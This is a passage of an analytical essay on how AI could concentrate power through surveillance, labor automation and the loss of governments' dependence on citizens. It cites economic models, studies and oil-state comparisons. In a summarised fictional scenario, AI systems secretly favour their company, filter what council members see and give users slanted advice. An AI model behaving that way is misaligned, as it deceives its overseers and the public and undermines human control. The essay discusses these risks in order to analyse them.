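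Language models remove much of this limit, because they can read ordinary messages and judge what they mean. Suppose 100 million people each send 50 messages a day, and each message is 50 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes). That makes 5 billion messages and 250 billion tokens a day. If a model costs $0.10 per million tokens, reading everything costs $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. Without a model, the same work would take a million people, each reading 5,000 messages a day.

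The price of $0.10 per million tokens is an assumption, and a stronger model would cost more, but it could still be cheaper than human readers. At $10 per million tokens, a hundred times as much, the model would cost $2.5 million a day, while a million human readers paid only $10 a day each would cost $10 million. The model stays cheaper until the price passes $40 per million tokens. A government would also have to pay to collect and store the messages, and it can't read encrypted ones unless it gets into people's phones or forces companies to help.

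Errors are a more serious objection. If the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would raise 5 million false alarms a day. Spending a minute on each would take more than 10,000 officials. In 2020 Frantz and colleagues wrote that digital autocracies might be unable to use all the data they collected. But a government could now have a stronger model check the flagged messages first. Checking each one with 1,000 tokens of surrounding conversation would cost $50,000 a day at $10 per million tokens. Many mistakes would remain, and they would be a real obstacle for a government that had to justify each arrest in court, but they might not matter to one that mainly wanted people to be afraid.

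Language models therefore do give governments a new surveillance capability. They can read text in bulk, which lets a government look for people who are still discussing a protest, whereas facial recognition made it easy to identify those who had attended one.

### Amodei's warning

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that "powerful AI" could enable global totalitarianism. He describes powerful AI as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. To prevent totalitarianism, he favors strict export controls on the hardware that AI needs and legal limits on AI surveillance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing China as an autocracy that runs a "high-tech surveillance state" and is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

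Amodei has a commercial interest here, since export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He counts AI companies among the dangers and admits that this is awkward for someone who runs one. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Anthropic had a US defense contract worth up to $200 million and supplied its Claude model to classified networks through Palantir, whose software ICE uses. It argues that his products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

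That is a good reason to be wary of his emphasis on China, but a weaker reason to dismiss his other main demand. The Decoder summarizes that demand as a rule that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. Such a rule would limit what Anthropic could sell to its own government. It is also close to what AI Now wants, though AI Now thinks democracies have already crossed that line with much less capable technology.

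### Why surveillance favors people already in office

Surveillance mostly strengthens whoever already rules, because a plotter outside the government has no tax records or border checkpoints and can't force anyone to accept a face scan. In a democracy, it especially raises the risk of executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader already in office removes checks on power step by step. Such a leader might search pooled records for an irregularity in a rival's taxes, find out which official had spoken to a journalist, and identify the people who marched against a new law on the courts. Each step could have a legal excuse. None of them needs AGI, and existing software could help with them all.

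Some of the conditions are already in place in the United States. *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch* (Sharma, 2026) argues that automated immigration enforcement sidesteps institutional accountability and that nobody can switch it off. *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* (Quintin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that the surveillance industry and its data will be an irresistible tool for anti-democratic forces as long as they exist. The government keeps Mobile Fortify photographs for fifteen years, a period that includes at least three presidential elections, so presidents not yet elected could inherit them.

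This forecast goes beyond the evidence. Beraja and colleagues studied a one-party state, Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships, and ICE's main targets cannot vote. Nobody has yet measured whether AI surveillance helps an elected leader weaken courts or win elections. American checks also still work to some extent. Lawsuits and records requests revealed much of what the public knows about ICE's tools.

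AI that reads documents cheaply can help citizens too. If a newspaper won the release of a million pages of government records, a model could read them all for $50, assuming 500 tokens a page and the price used above. Social media also helped the public at first. Frantz and colleagues credit it with helping to bring down long-ruling dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen, before other governments learned to use it against protesters. But a government can demand documents, while a newspaper may have to sue for them. Citizens would benefit only as long as judges could make officials hand records over, and a leader bent on aggrandizement would have good reason to attack that power early.

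### The people who make the arrests

Surveillance can reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. ICE, by contrast, has hired new staff and contractors while buying more software. A longer list of targets creates more work for the agents who have to find and arrest them.

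Those people can refuse. On October 9, 1989, tens of thousands of demonstrators marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, and the government had assembled a large force in the city, but the force did not stop the march. Better information about the marchers would have made little difference. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Better information about the police might help a ruler keep them obedient. Frantz and colleagues note that autocrats also use digital tools to watch their own officials. Officers refuse orders more readily when they expect their colleagues to refuse too, so a government that read their messages could find the doubters and remove them before they had spoken to one another. This is probably the most dangerous use of automated message reading, because it weakens the last check on a ruler whom the courts can no longer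 restrain. But the ruler would still need people willing to remove the doubters, and others willing to punish anyone who refused to do so, unless machines could make the arrests, which better surveillance alone would not make possible.

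## Labor: from weaker bargaining power to work without people

Employers, like rulers, depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Workers can slow down, quit or strike, and much of the AI Now Institute's account of labor describes software that makes it harder for them to do so. If human labor became fully obsolete, refusing would no longer give workers any bargaining power, because employers wouldn't need them.

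### How employers use AI to weaken workers

Algorithmic management means using software to assign work, set its pace and punish people who fall behind. Amazon's tracking of warehouse workers is a leading example. Brennan and colleagues cite a Senate investigation from late 2024, which linked Amazon's productivity quotas to high injury rates and found its workers almost twice as likely to get hurt as those in other warehouses. Workers also describe a cycle in which the pace becomes unsustainable and Amazon fires them, then later rehires them at starting pay.

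Software can also lower pay more directly. On some apps for temporary nursing shifts, nurses have to bid against one another for work. The research project Fairwork examined eleven large platform companies and found only one that made sure its workers earned the federal minimum wage.

The critics also object to deskilling, in which AI takes over the skilled part of a job and leaves a person to do the rest or check the results. Brennan and colleagues argue that software engineers whose employers press them to use Microsoft's Copilot write more code but undercut their own trade. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed its members in 2024 and reported that AI undermines nurses' clinical judgment, though a union's survey of its own members is not neutral evidence. More specifically, nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente objected to a system that underestimated how sick patients were,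 and therefore how many nurses the hospital needed.

AI products also rely on workers whom customers never see, so the products seem more automatic than they are. These workers label images, rate a model's answers and remove disturbing material, often for contractors in Africa and other low-wage regions.

Finally, an employer can benefit from the threat of automation without automating anything. A worker who thinks a chatbot could take her job is less likely to ask for a raise. Klarna boasted about its chatbot while preparing to sell shares to the public, and Brennan and colleagues presume it wanted to impress investors. Such a boast can also frighten workers at other companies.

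Brennan and colleagues do not think automation has to hurt workers. American factories automated their machine tools quickly around the Second World War, yet average wages grew and the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, held steady. They credit strong unions and federal policy for this, and blame Reagan-era policies for reversing the gains. On this view, pay depends mostly on bargaining power, and unions can regain the power they have lost.

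All of these practices depend on firms still wanting people's work. Amazon times its workers because it needs them to move packages, and a threat to replace someone holds down pay only while that person still has the job. In 1962 the economist Joan Robinson, thinking of poor countries with too few jobs, remarked that being exploited by capitalists was much less miserable than not being exploited at all. If human labor became fully obsolete, everyone who lives by working would be in that worse position. Their exploitation would end rather than intensify, because employers would have no use for them.

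### A simple model of automation and pay

Suppose the economy's output depends on many different tasks, and machines do a share *b* of them. In the simplest version of the model, the owners of the machines receive a share *b* of all income and workers receive the rest, so the labor share is 1 − *b*. If total output is *Y* and there are *L* workers, each of them earns:

wage = (1 − *b*) × *Y* / *L*

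With ten workers, half the tasks automated and an output of 100, the wage is 5. If machines do 90 percent of the tasks and output rises to 600, the wage is 6. Workers end up slightly better off even though their share of output falls from 50 to 10 percent. Output would have had to reach 500 to keep the wage at 5.

The formula stops working close to full automation, because people can also do the tasks that machines do. Suppose a machine can do one person's work for 2. A worker can always offer to do a machine's job for 2, so the wage won't fall below that. Once machines can do every task, no employer will pay more than 2 either.

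| Share of tasks that machines do | Total output | Wage by the formula | Wage if a machine costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 55% | 101 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 600 | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, ten workers together receive 20 out of 2,000, or 1 percent. They can keep their jobs only if they can live on 2 each. If food and housing cost 3 per person, nobody could afford to work at the machine's price, and human labor would be fully obsolete.

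The second row supports the AI Now Institute's claim that technology doesn't have to work well to do harm. Up to a point, mediocre automation is worse for wages than excellent automation. In that row, machines take over a few more tasks but barely raise output, so workers lose part of their share and gain almost nothing in return.

The formula also assumes that employers compete for workers and pay them everything they contribute. If employers use surveillance or secret pay-setting to keep a fifth of that, the wage of 6 falls to 4.8, which is less than workers earned before the machines improved. A union could win that fifth back. But in the last row it could not push the wage above 2, because employers would buy machines instead.

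### What economists expect from full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh built a more detailed version of this model. They rank tasks by how much computation they require, and assume that AI can do every task below a limit that rises exponentially. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a shorter overview of the same scenarios, stresses that the results depend on how complex the tasks are and how fast AI improves.

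In the business-as-usual scenario, there are always harder tasks left for people. Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages both rise by about 2 percent a year. In two other scenarios, human tasks have a maximum complexity, which AI reaches after 20 years in one and five years in the other. Korinek and Suh took these timelines from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In the 20-year scenario, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

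Wages can collapse before machines can do every task, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing about 61 percent of tasks. In their model, if the number of machines never grew, the turning point would come at 82 percent. Past that point, the remaining tasks could not usefully employ all workers, and some would have to compete with machines at the machines' price. With their starting values, the wage after the collapse would be a little more than a third of the initial wage. Investment in new machines delays the turning point, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

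In the last scenario, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress. Wages collapse but begin to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that people had become permanently unnecessary.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot. The first is that no truly new tasks appear. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old basic skills. Writing instructions for an AI model, for example, combines planning, reading and judging. The second is that a single household owns all the machines and supplies all the labor, so it grows richer even while its wages collapse. Most real workers own few machines, so they would mainly experience the collapse in wages.

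In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who has advised Anthropic since May 2025, is less pessimistic about wages. He defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing into any useful kind of work. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. In his account, computers eventually take over all the bottlenecks, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power. The wage for any skill cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace it, so labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing grows.

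But Restrepo also argues that workers' total pay would never fall below its level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they had produced before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much outside it. This applies to workers as a group, so individuals could still lose a lot. The argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, since AGI would help expand supplies of energy and usable land.

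The two models differ mainly in their starting conditions. Restrepo's workers start without computers or other scarce resources, so they need only one another to recreate their old economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with many machines that raise their pay, and they would have to rent those machines at the higher price found in an automated economy. Today's workers also depend on machines, land and energy, so Korinek and Suh's warning seems closer to their situation.

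Restrepo expects a gradual transition if computing power is scarce, and a series of sudden losses if it is plentiful and each new method spreads at once. Computing still seems scarce by his own figures. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can do 10²¹ calculations per second, and he puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. All the world's computers would then equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If capacity tripled every year, matching eight billion brains would take roughly 10 to 15 years. These numbers are very rough, since AI may need much less computing than a brain for some jobs and much more for others.

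Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected far smaller effects in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could profitably take over about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and reduce their cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7 percent over the decade. He drew on studies of early chatbots and similar tools, so his estimate covers modest automation, not AGI. It is probably too low for today's AI, but the table's second row shows why small gains would not necessarily be good news for workers.

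### Call centers and entry-level jobs

Call centers are a good place to look for AI replacing workers, because chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The company examined 70 quarters since 2009, and employment fell year over year only in the latest eight. In middle-income countries, call center jobs kept pace with other white-collar jobs until ChatGPT appeared. They then stalled or declined while the others kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation.

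These figures are consistent with workers being replaced in one occupation, though the occupation is far from disappearing after a fall of 5.3 percent in more than two years. The workers' outcomes fit the critics' account better. Of those in middle-income countries who moved to other work, half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, software or similar fields where pay was higher.

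The Philippines does not fit either pattern. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry's association counted about 60,000 new workers that year. The total includes other office services, so growth in those could hide a decline in call centers. Work may also have moved there from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI may be lowering language barriers and so making labor easier to trade between countries. An earlier translation feature on eBay increased international exports by 17.5 percent. If Harrington is right, AI is now creating demand for some workers, much as railways once did for horses. Others quoted by Fortune think the industry survives because of AI's weaknesses, which would protect workers only until AI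 improved.

The strongest evidence of harm to a particular group concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. This figure measures a gap between occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent, for example, employment in the most exposed ones would have fallen by about 11 percent.

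The gap has widened steadily since the three economists first reported it in August 2025. Companies hire less when borrowing is expensive, and in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that interest rates affect employment overall. But they argue that rates do not explain why entry-level workers in exposed jobs did so much worse. Payroll records alone can't rule out that some other difference between occupations caused the gap.

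Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. One plausible reason is that AI can do many beginners' tasks but not those that take years to learn. If so, AI is partly replacing young workers and also weakening their bargaining power, because they have fewer employers to choose from. Employers may later face a shortage of experienced workers, because people who never get a first job do not gain experience.

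### More code, but little more software

AI has advanced furthest in software, which shows how people can remain necessary after machines have taken over much of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, which avoided comparisons with people who might have been using other AI tools privately.

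Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, produced 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes, and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that people can install. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use did not. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, so it may miss some of the benefit.

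Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks such as code review. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. In a simplified case with two equally important stages, this implies that unlimited code would increase finished software by only about 26 percent if human review stayed the same. This limit would no longer apply if AI could also do the reviewing.

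These results fit the middle of the task model, where machines do more of the work and everything else depends on the tasks that humans still do. They do not fit the replacement of workers, and they do not show falling pay.

Most businesses are at an earlier stage. About a quarter of US companies use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit. Adoption alone is not evidence of weaker bargaining power or replacement, since a company may use AI to help, monitor or replace its workers.

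Tests on whole paid projects come closer to measuring whether AI can replace workers. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including videos, games and architectural designs. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's version. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Agents have improved so much since then that this figure is useful only as a baseline.

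### When full automation might come

Forecasters disagree widely about dates, and few forecast the full obsolescence of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts for a narrower milestone, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

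Full obsolescence would probably come later, because machines would also have to do physical work and cost less than people in every job. But these forecasters answered in April and May 2026, before some of the year's largest advances. Their dates are also well after 2028 to 2043, the five-to-twenty-year range that Korinek and Suh took from Hinton.

### From cheaper workers to no workers

To replace workers rather than only weaken their bargaining power, AI would have to take over the steps that now delay the rest of the work. In software, these include reviewing code and deciding what to build. In warehouses and hospitals, they also include physical work, and automating that depends on progress in robotics. AI would then have to do all of this for less than a person needs to live on, and companies would have to adopt it faster than new demand created other work for people.

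Employment figures might give little warning, because automating one step can make the people at the next step more valuable. It would be more telling if software releases started to catch up with commits, or if experienced workers started to fall behind as young ones already have. A falling labor share in a rapidly growing economy would be even stronger evidence. Layoffs in one occupation are weaker evidence as long as most of those workers can find other jobs, even if those jobs are worse.

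Until then, automation could even strengthen some workers. In the task model every task is essential, so a strike by all ten workers stops all production. With half the tasks automated, the workers together earn 50 and can halt an output of 100. With 90 percent automated, they earn 60 and can halt an output of 600. Their power to disrupt grows much faster than their pay, as long as workers displaced elsewhere don't replace them. Once machines can do everything, a strike costs employers nothing, because the 20 of output they lose equals the 20 they save in wages.

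Unions have already won some limits on AI. Andrea Dehlendorf, who wrote the labor section of Brennan and colleagues' report, describes how nurses at the University of Southern California's hospitals got a commitment that AI would not replace them. Kaiser's nurses stopped the system they had objected to and got a committee to oversee it. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 and won some protection against AI in their contracts. In Pennsylvania, a public employees' union negotiated a worker board to oversee the state's use of generative AI. But Dehlendorf acknowledges that hardly any technology workers belong to unions, although those who build AI would be in an especially good position to influence it.

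A hospital's promise not to replace nurses lasts only as long as the contract, and the hospital may have to compete with others that made no such promise. Laws that apply to every employer would be more durable. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, could keep wages growing even after machines could do those jobs. Slowing automation could also raise wages, though society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

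*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes bargaining over information as well as labor. Journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would form groups that negotiate with AI companies over the use of their work and data. One writer has almost no leverage, because a company can do without any single text, but a group that controlled most new reporting could demand payment or restrict how companies used it. Governments would have to make clear that such groups do not violate antitrust law, and the groups would have to stop companies from copying the material from other sources. The groups' leverage would shrink if AI began to produce the new knowledge its developers needed, which could happen at about the same time as strikes lost their force.

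After full automation, people could still organize, but any income above what a machine would cost to do the same work would have to come from law or ownership. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Whether governments would keep making these payments to people whose work they no longer needed is a political question. Unions would be better placed to demand a share of the machines, or a legal right to part of their earnings, before full automation, while strikes still cost employers money.

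## Political power when governments and firms need people less

A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a financial reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies instead, that reason would weaken without anyone breaking the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to economies, cultures and states, arguing that people could slowly lose influence as all three came to need them less. Companies and officials following their ordinary incentives could bring this about without a coup, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that sought power.

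### What people gain from being needed

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep large institutions working roughly in their favor. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and unintentionally because institutions need them. Companies pay wages to get work done, and shops stock what workers want because workers have wages to spend. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

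Household spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy. People could lose most of the influence this gives them and still grow richer. Suppose households spend 70 in an economy of 100. If the economy grows to 2,000 and their spending doubles to 140, they can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy falls from 70 percent to 7 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that households can no longer afford necessities.

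Some of the pressure to replace workers with AI has little to do with how good AI is. Employers must pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions for human workers but not for software. And people who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer qualified applicants and a stronger case for automation.

The argument about culture is less precise. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competitors for human followers. A harmful idea can spread, but it loses its followers if it ruins the community that holds it. If AI wrote, recommended and even consumed much of a society's media, an idea could flourish without much human support. Their example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them,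 and companies trained later models on data that included the resulting text. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behavior in other companies' models. But Sydney did little harm and was spread mostly by people, so it is weak evidence for a claim about whole cultures.

The argument about the state draws more on history. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues trace representative institutions partly to rulers' dependence on their people. Governments that needed skilled workers built schools, and governments that needed motivated soldiers extended political rights. Officials also soften the law when they use judgment in applying it. AI could weaken this dependence by producing taxable profits and doing the work of soldiers and officials. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing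 law means.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can spread harm through the same connections that people usually expect to restrain them, such as government regulation of companies and the influence of public opinion on governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes. An AI company could do the same after replacing its workers. It would have higher profits to spend on lobbying against limits on automation, while the people who wanted those limits would have lower incomes. Weaker limits would let it replace more workers, which would make the next political fight even more unequal.

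The universal income that Restrepo proposes would also give the state more economic leverage over people. If wages collapse and the state pays everyone an income, people who used to fund the state will depend on it, and they will lose the leverage they had over it. This problem may not be fatal, because pensioners in rich democracies already depend heavily on state payments and politicians are still afraid to cross them. But the comparison is limited, because pensioners are a minority and other people's work pays for their pensions.

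*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) places slow harms of this kind within a wider account of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. In the version Kasirzadeh calls decisive, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative version, smaller harms build up and weaken society until it collapses under a shock that it would otherwise have survived. Climate change builds up similarly, through many emissions that are each minor. The paper imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media has made rational public debate almost impossible, and attackers use networks of hacked household devices against power grids.

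The critics already study most of these harms. Geoffrey Hinton once told CNN that he did not consider Timnit Gebru's concerns as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh argues that the two sets of concerns may belong to the same causal chain. Surveillance, for example, can provoke resistance, which governments answer with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round. The link is plausible, but the 2040 scenario is a thought experiment and cannot show that the harms would accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues' version does not require a collapse. Services could keep improving while people's say in them shrank, which would make the loss harder to notice.

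### The comparison with oil

Some governments already rely on revenue that depends little on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares future AI revenue with oil revenue. Both require enormous investment, are controlled by a few owners, and can make a government rich without a productive population. Political scientists call a state funded this way a rentier state. It has little financial reason to build schools, because educated citizens would add little to its revenue.

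Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If all other revenue stayed the same, company taxes would have to bring in about three times as much to match oil's share in Norway and 23 times as much to match its share in Saudi Arabia. Company taxes would have to grow much less if wages collapsed, because income tax revenue would collapse too.

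Rulers with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. The Intelligence Curse quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been desperately poor in the 1970s. By 2010 Oman had cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would still fear revolt with AI, which could help them detect rebels early and defeat them with drones.

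Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. He tested three explanations: oil might let a government keep taxes low and buy support, pay for stronger security forces, or produce growth without the social changes that usually encourage democracy.

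Low taxes are the closest match to Drago and Laine's argument, but specialists disagree about their political effects. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand accountable government, though harsh taxes had caused revolts. More than a decade later, Ross (2013) reported in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that researchers still had no consensus on how oil produced its effects.

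The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and concluded that there was no resource curse. Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The big oil change* and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which only gained control of the oil money in the 1970s.

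If that is correct, it matters who collects the money from AI. Private companies collect it today, so the governments that host them do not yet resemble oil states. Those governments would resemble oil states more if they taxed AI very heavily or owned it. Unfortunately, they might have to do so to support people who could no longer earn wages.

The evidence on oil is also much clearer for dictatorships than for democracies. Ross concludes that oil's most reliable effect is to keep authoritarian governments in power, and notes that no country with high oil and gas income had become democratic since 1960. Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps bring them down in poorer countries. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while natural resources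 helped make them rich. On this evidence, AI revenue is more likely to keep China's Communist Party in power than to end elections in the United States.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press long before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A study by Masi and Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, however, has always needed its people. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still run its ministries, serve in its army and work on its oil platforms.

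### Oligarchy behind working elections

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how a wealthy country might become a democracy in name only. In its fictional scenario, a US company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists. Progress becomes very rapid, and rivals, including Chinese ones, follow within months. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

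By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power used for AI in the United States. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger does not go through, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the American economy has tripled. The executives could openly seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see.

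Besides gradual disempowerment, the story relies on a sudden acceleration in AI research and on the council's AI systems secretly favoring Apex. Without these two, Apex would still have a lot of influence through its council seats, large share of the tax base and good lobbyists, but a determined president could probably block the merger.

Control of public information is another major source of power in the story. Citizens who wonder about the merger ask their AI assistants, which argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. Nearly all of these assistants come from Apex or Paradox, so a citizen who compares two of them gets the same answer. Independent models, including open-weight ones, would make such a slant much easier to notice. This kind of control therefore requires a concentrated market or companies that benefit from the same answer.

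Owners can already influence what a model tells its users. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, cites tests in which Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions, in line with Chinese regulation. He also notes that Elon Musk and xAI promoted their Grok model as "anti-woke". Users know about both cases, but a hidden slant would be more dangerous.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described a less dramatic path in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, small groups within the parties still choose candidates, but they use biased AI systems from large technology companies, so the nominees tend to approve of what those companies do. Hardly anyone has a job, and candidates compete over who will offer the most generous state payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment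 and shape what people believe.

People might not understand what was happening in time to stop it. Hadshar thinks change could become too fast to follow, or powerful people could deliberately spread confusion. She says that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She worries more about AI that can do most or all human work, because ordinary people would then have nothing to withhold.

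### Votes, property and organized resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as mostly passive. People form opinions about a technology and organize around them, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals who may organize better than the machine breakers did. Jedlička expects serious conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has pushed aside. He adds that expecting very advanced AI could be enough to cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumor can ruin a healthy bank.

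This is a good criticism of any forecast in which people become irrelevant without resisting, but a weaker reason to expect that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, even though employers and armies still needed people then. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect AI-equipped police to predict and prevent it. That would require much more than governments' current surveillance tools.

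Property is another possible protection, since people who own shares in AI companies would profit from automation. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so property can protect a standard of living even when it doesn't protect influence. It also does little for the many people who own almost nothing.

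The vote is a stronger protection, because no democracy requires voters to have a job. As long as elections decided who governed, a majority could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. 80,000 Hours argues that elections might be too infrequent to guide very fast change, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them. Nobody has shown that these pressures would defeat a majority whose income was at stake, and the record of rich oil democracies gives some reason to doubt that they would.

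Most of today's politicians, generals and executives would also lose out if one company came to dominate, so they have good reason to prevent it. Their rivalry could prevent a single winner and still do little for everyone else. In the past, rival elites often courted the public because they needed workers or soldiers. If AI could fill both roles, elites would need the public only for its votes, and only in places where elections still mattered.

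Countries may also take different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its strong labor protections and welfare states, could absorb the shock better than the United States. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which limited AI to protect their citizens would fall behind, so the strongest economies would be those where people had the least say. That risk is serious for a country that refuses to use AI but smaller for one that uses it fully and shares the gains, though high taxes might drive some companies away.

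### How close this comes to the critics' account

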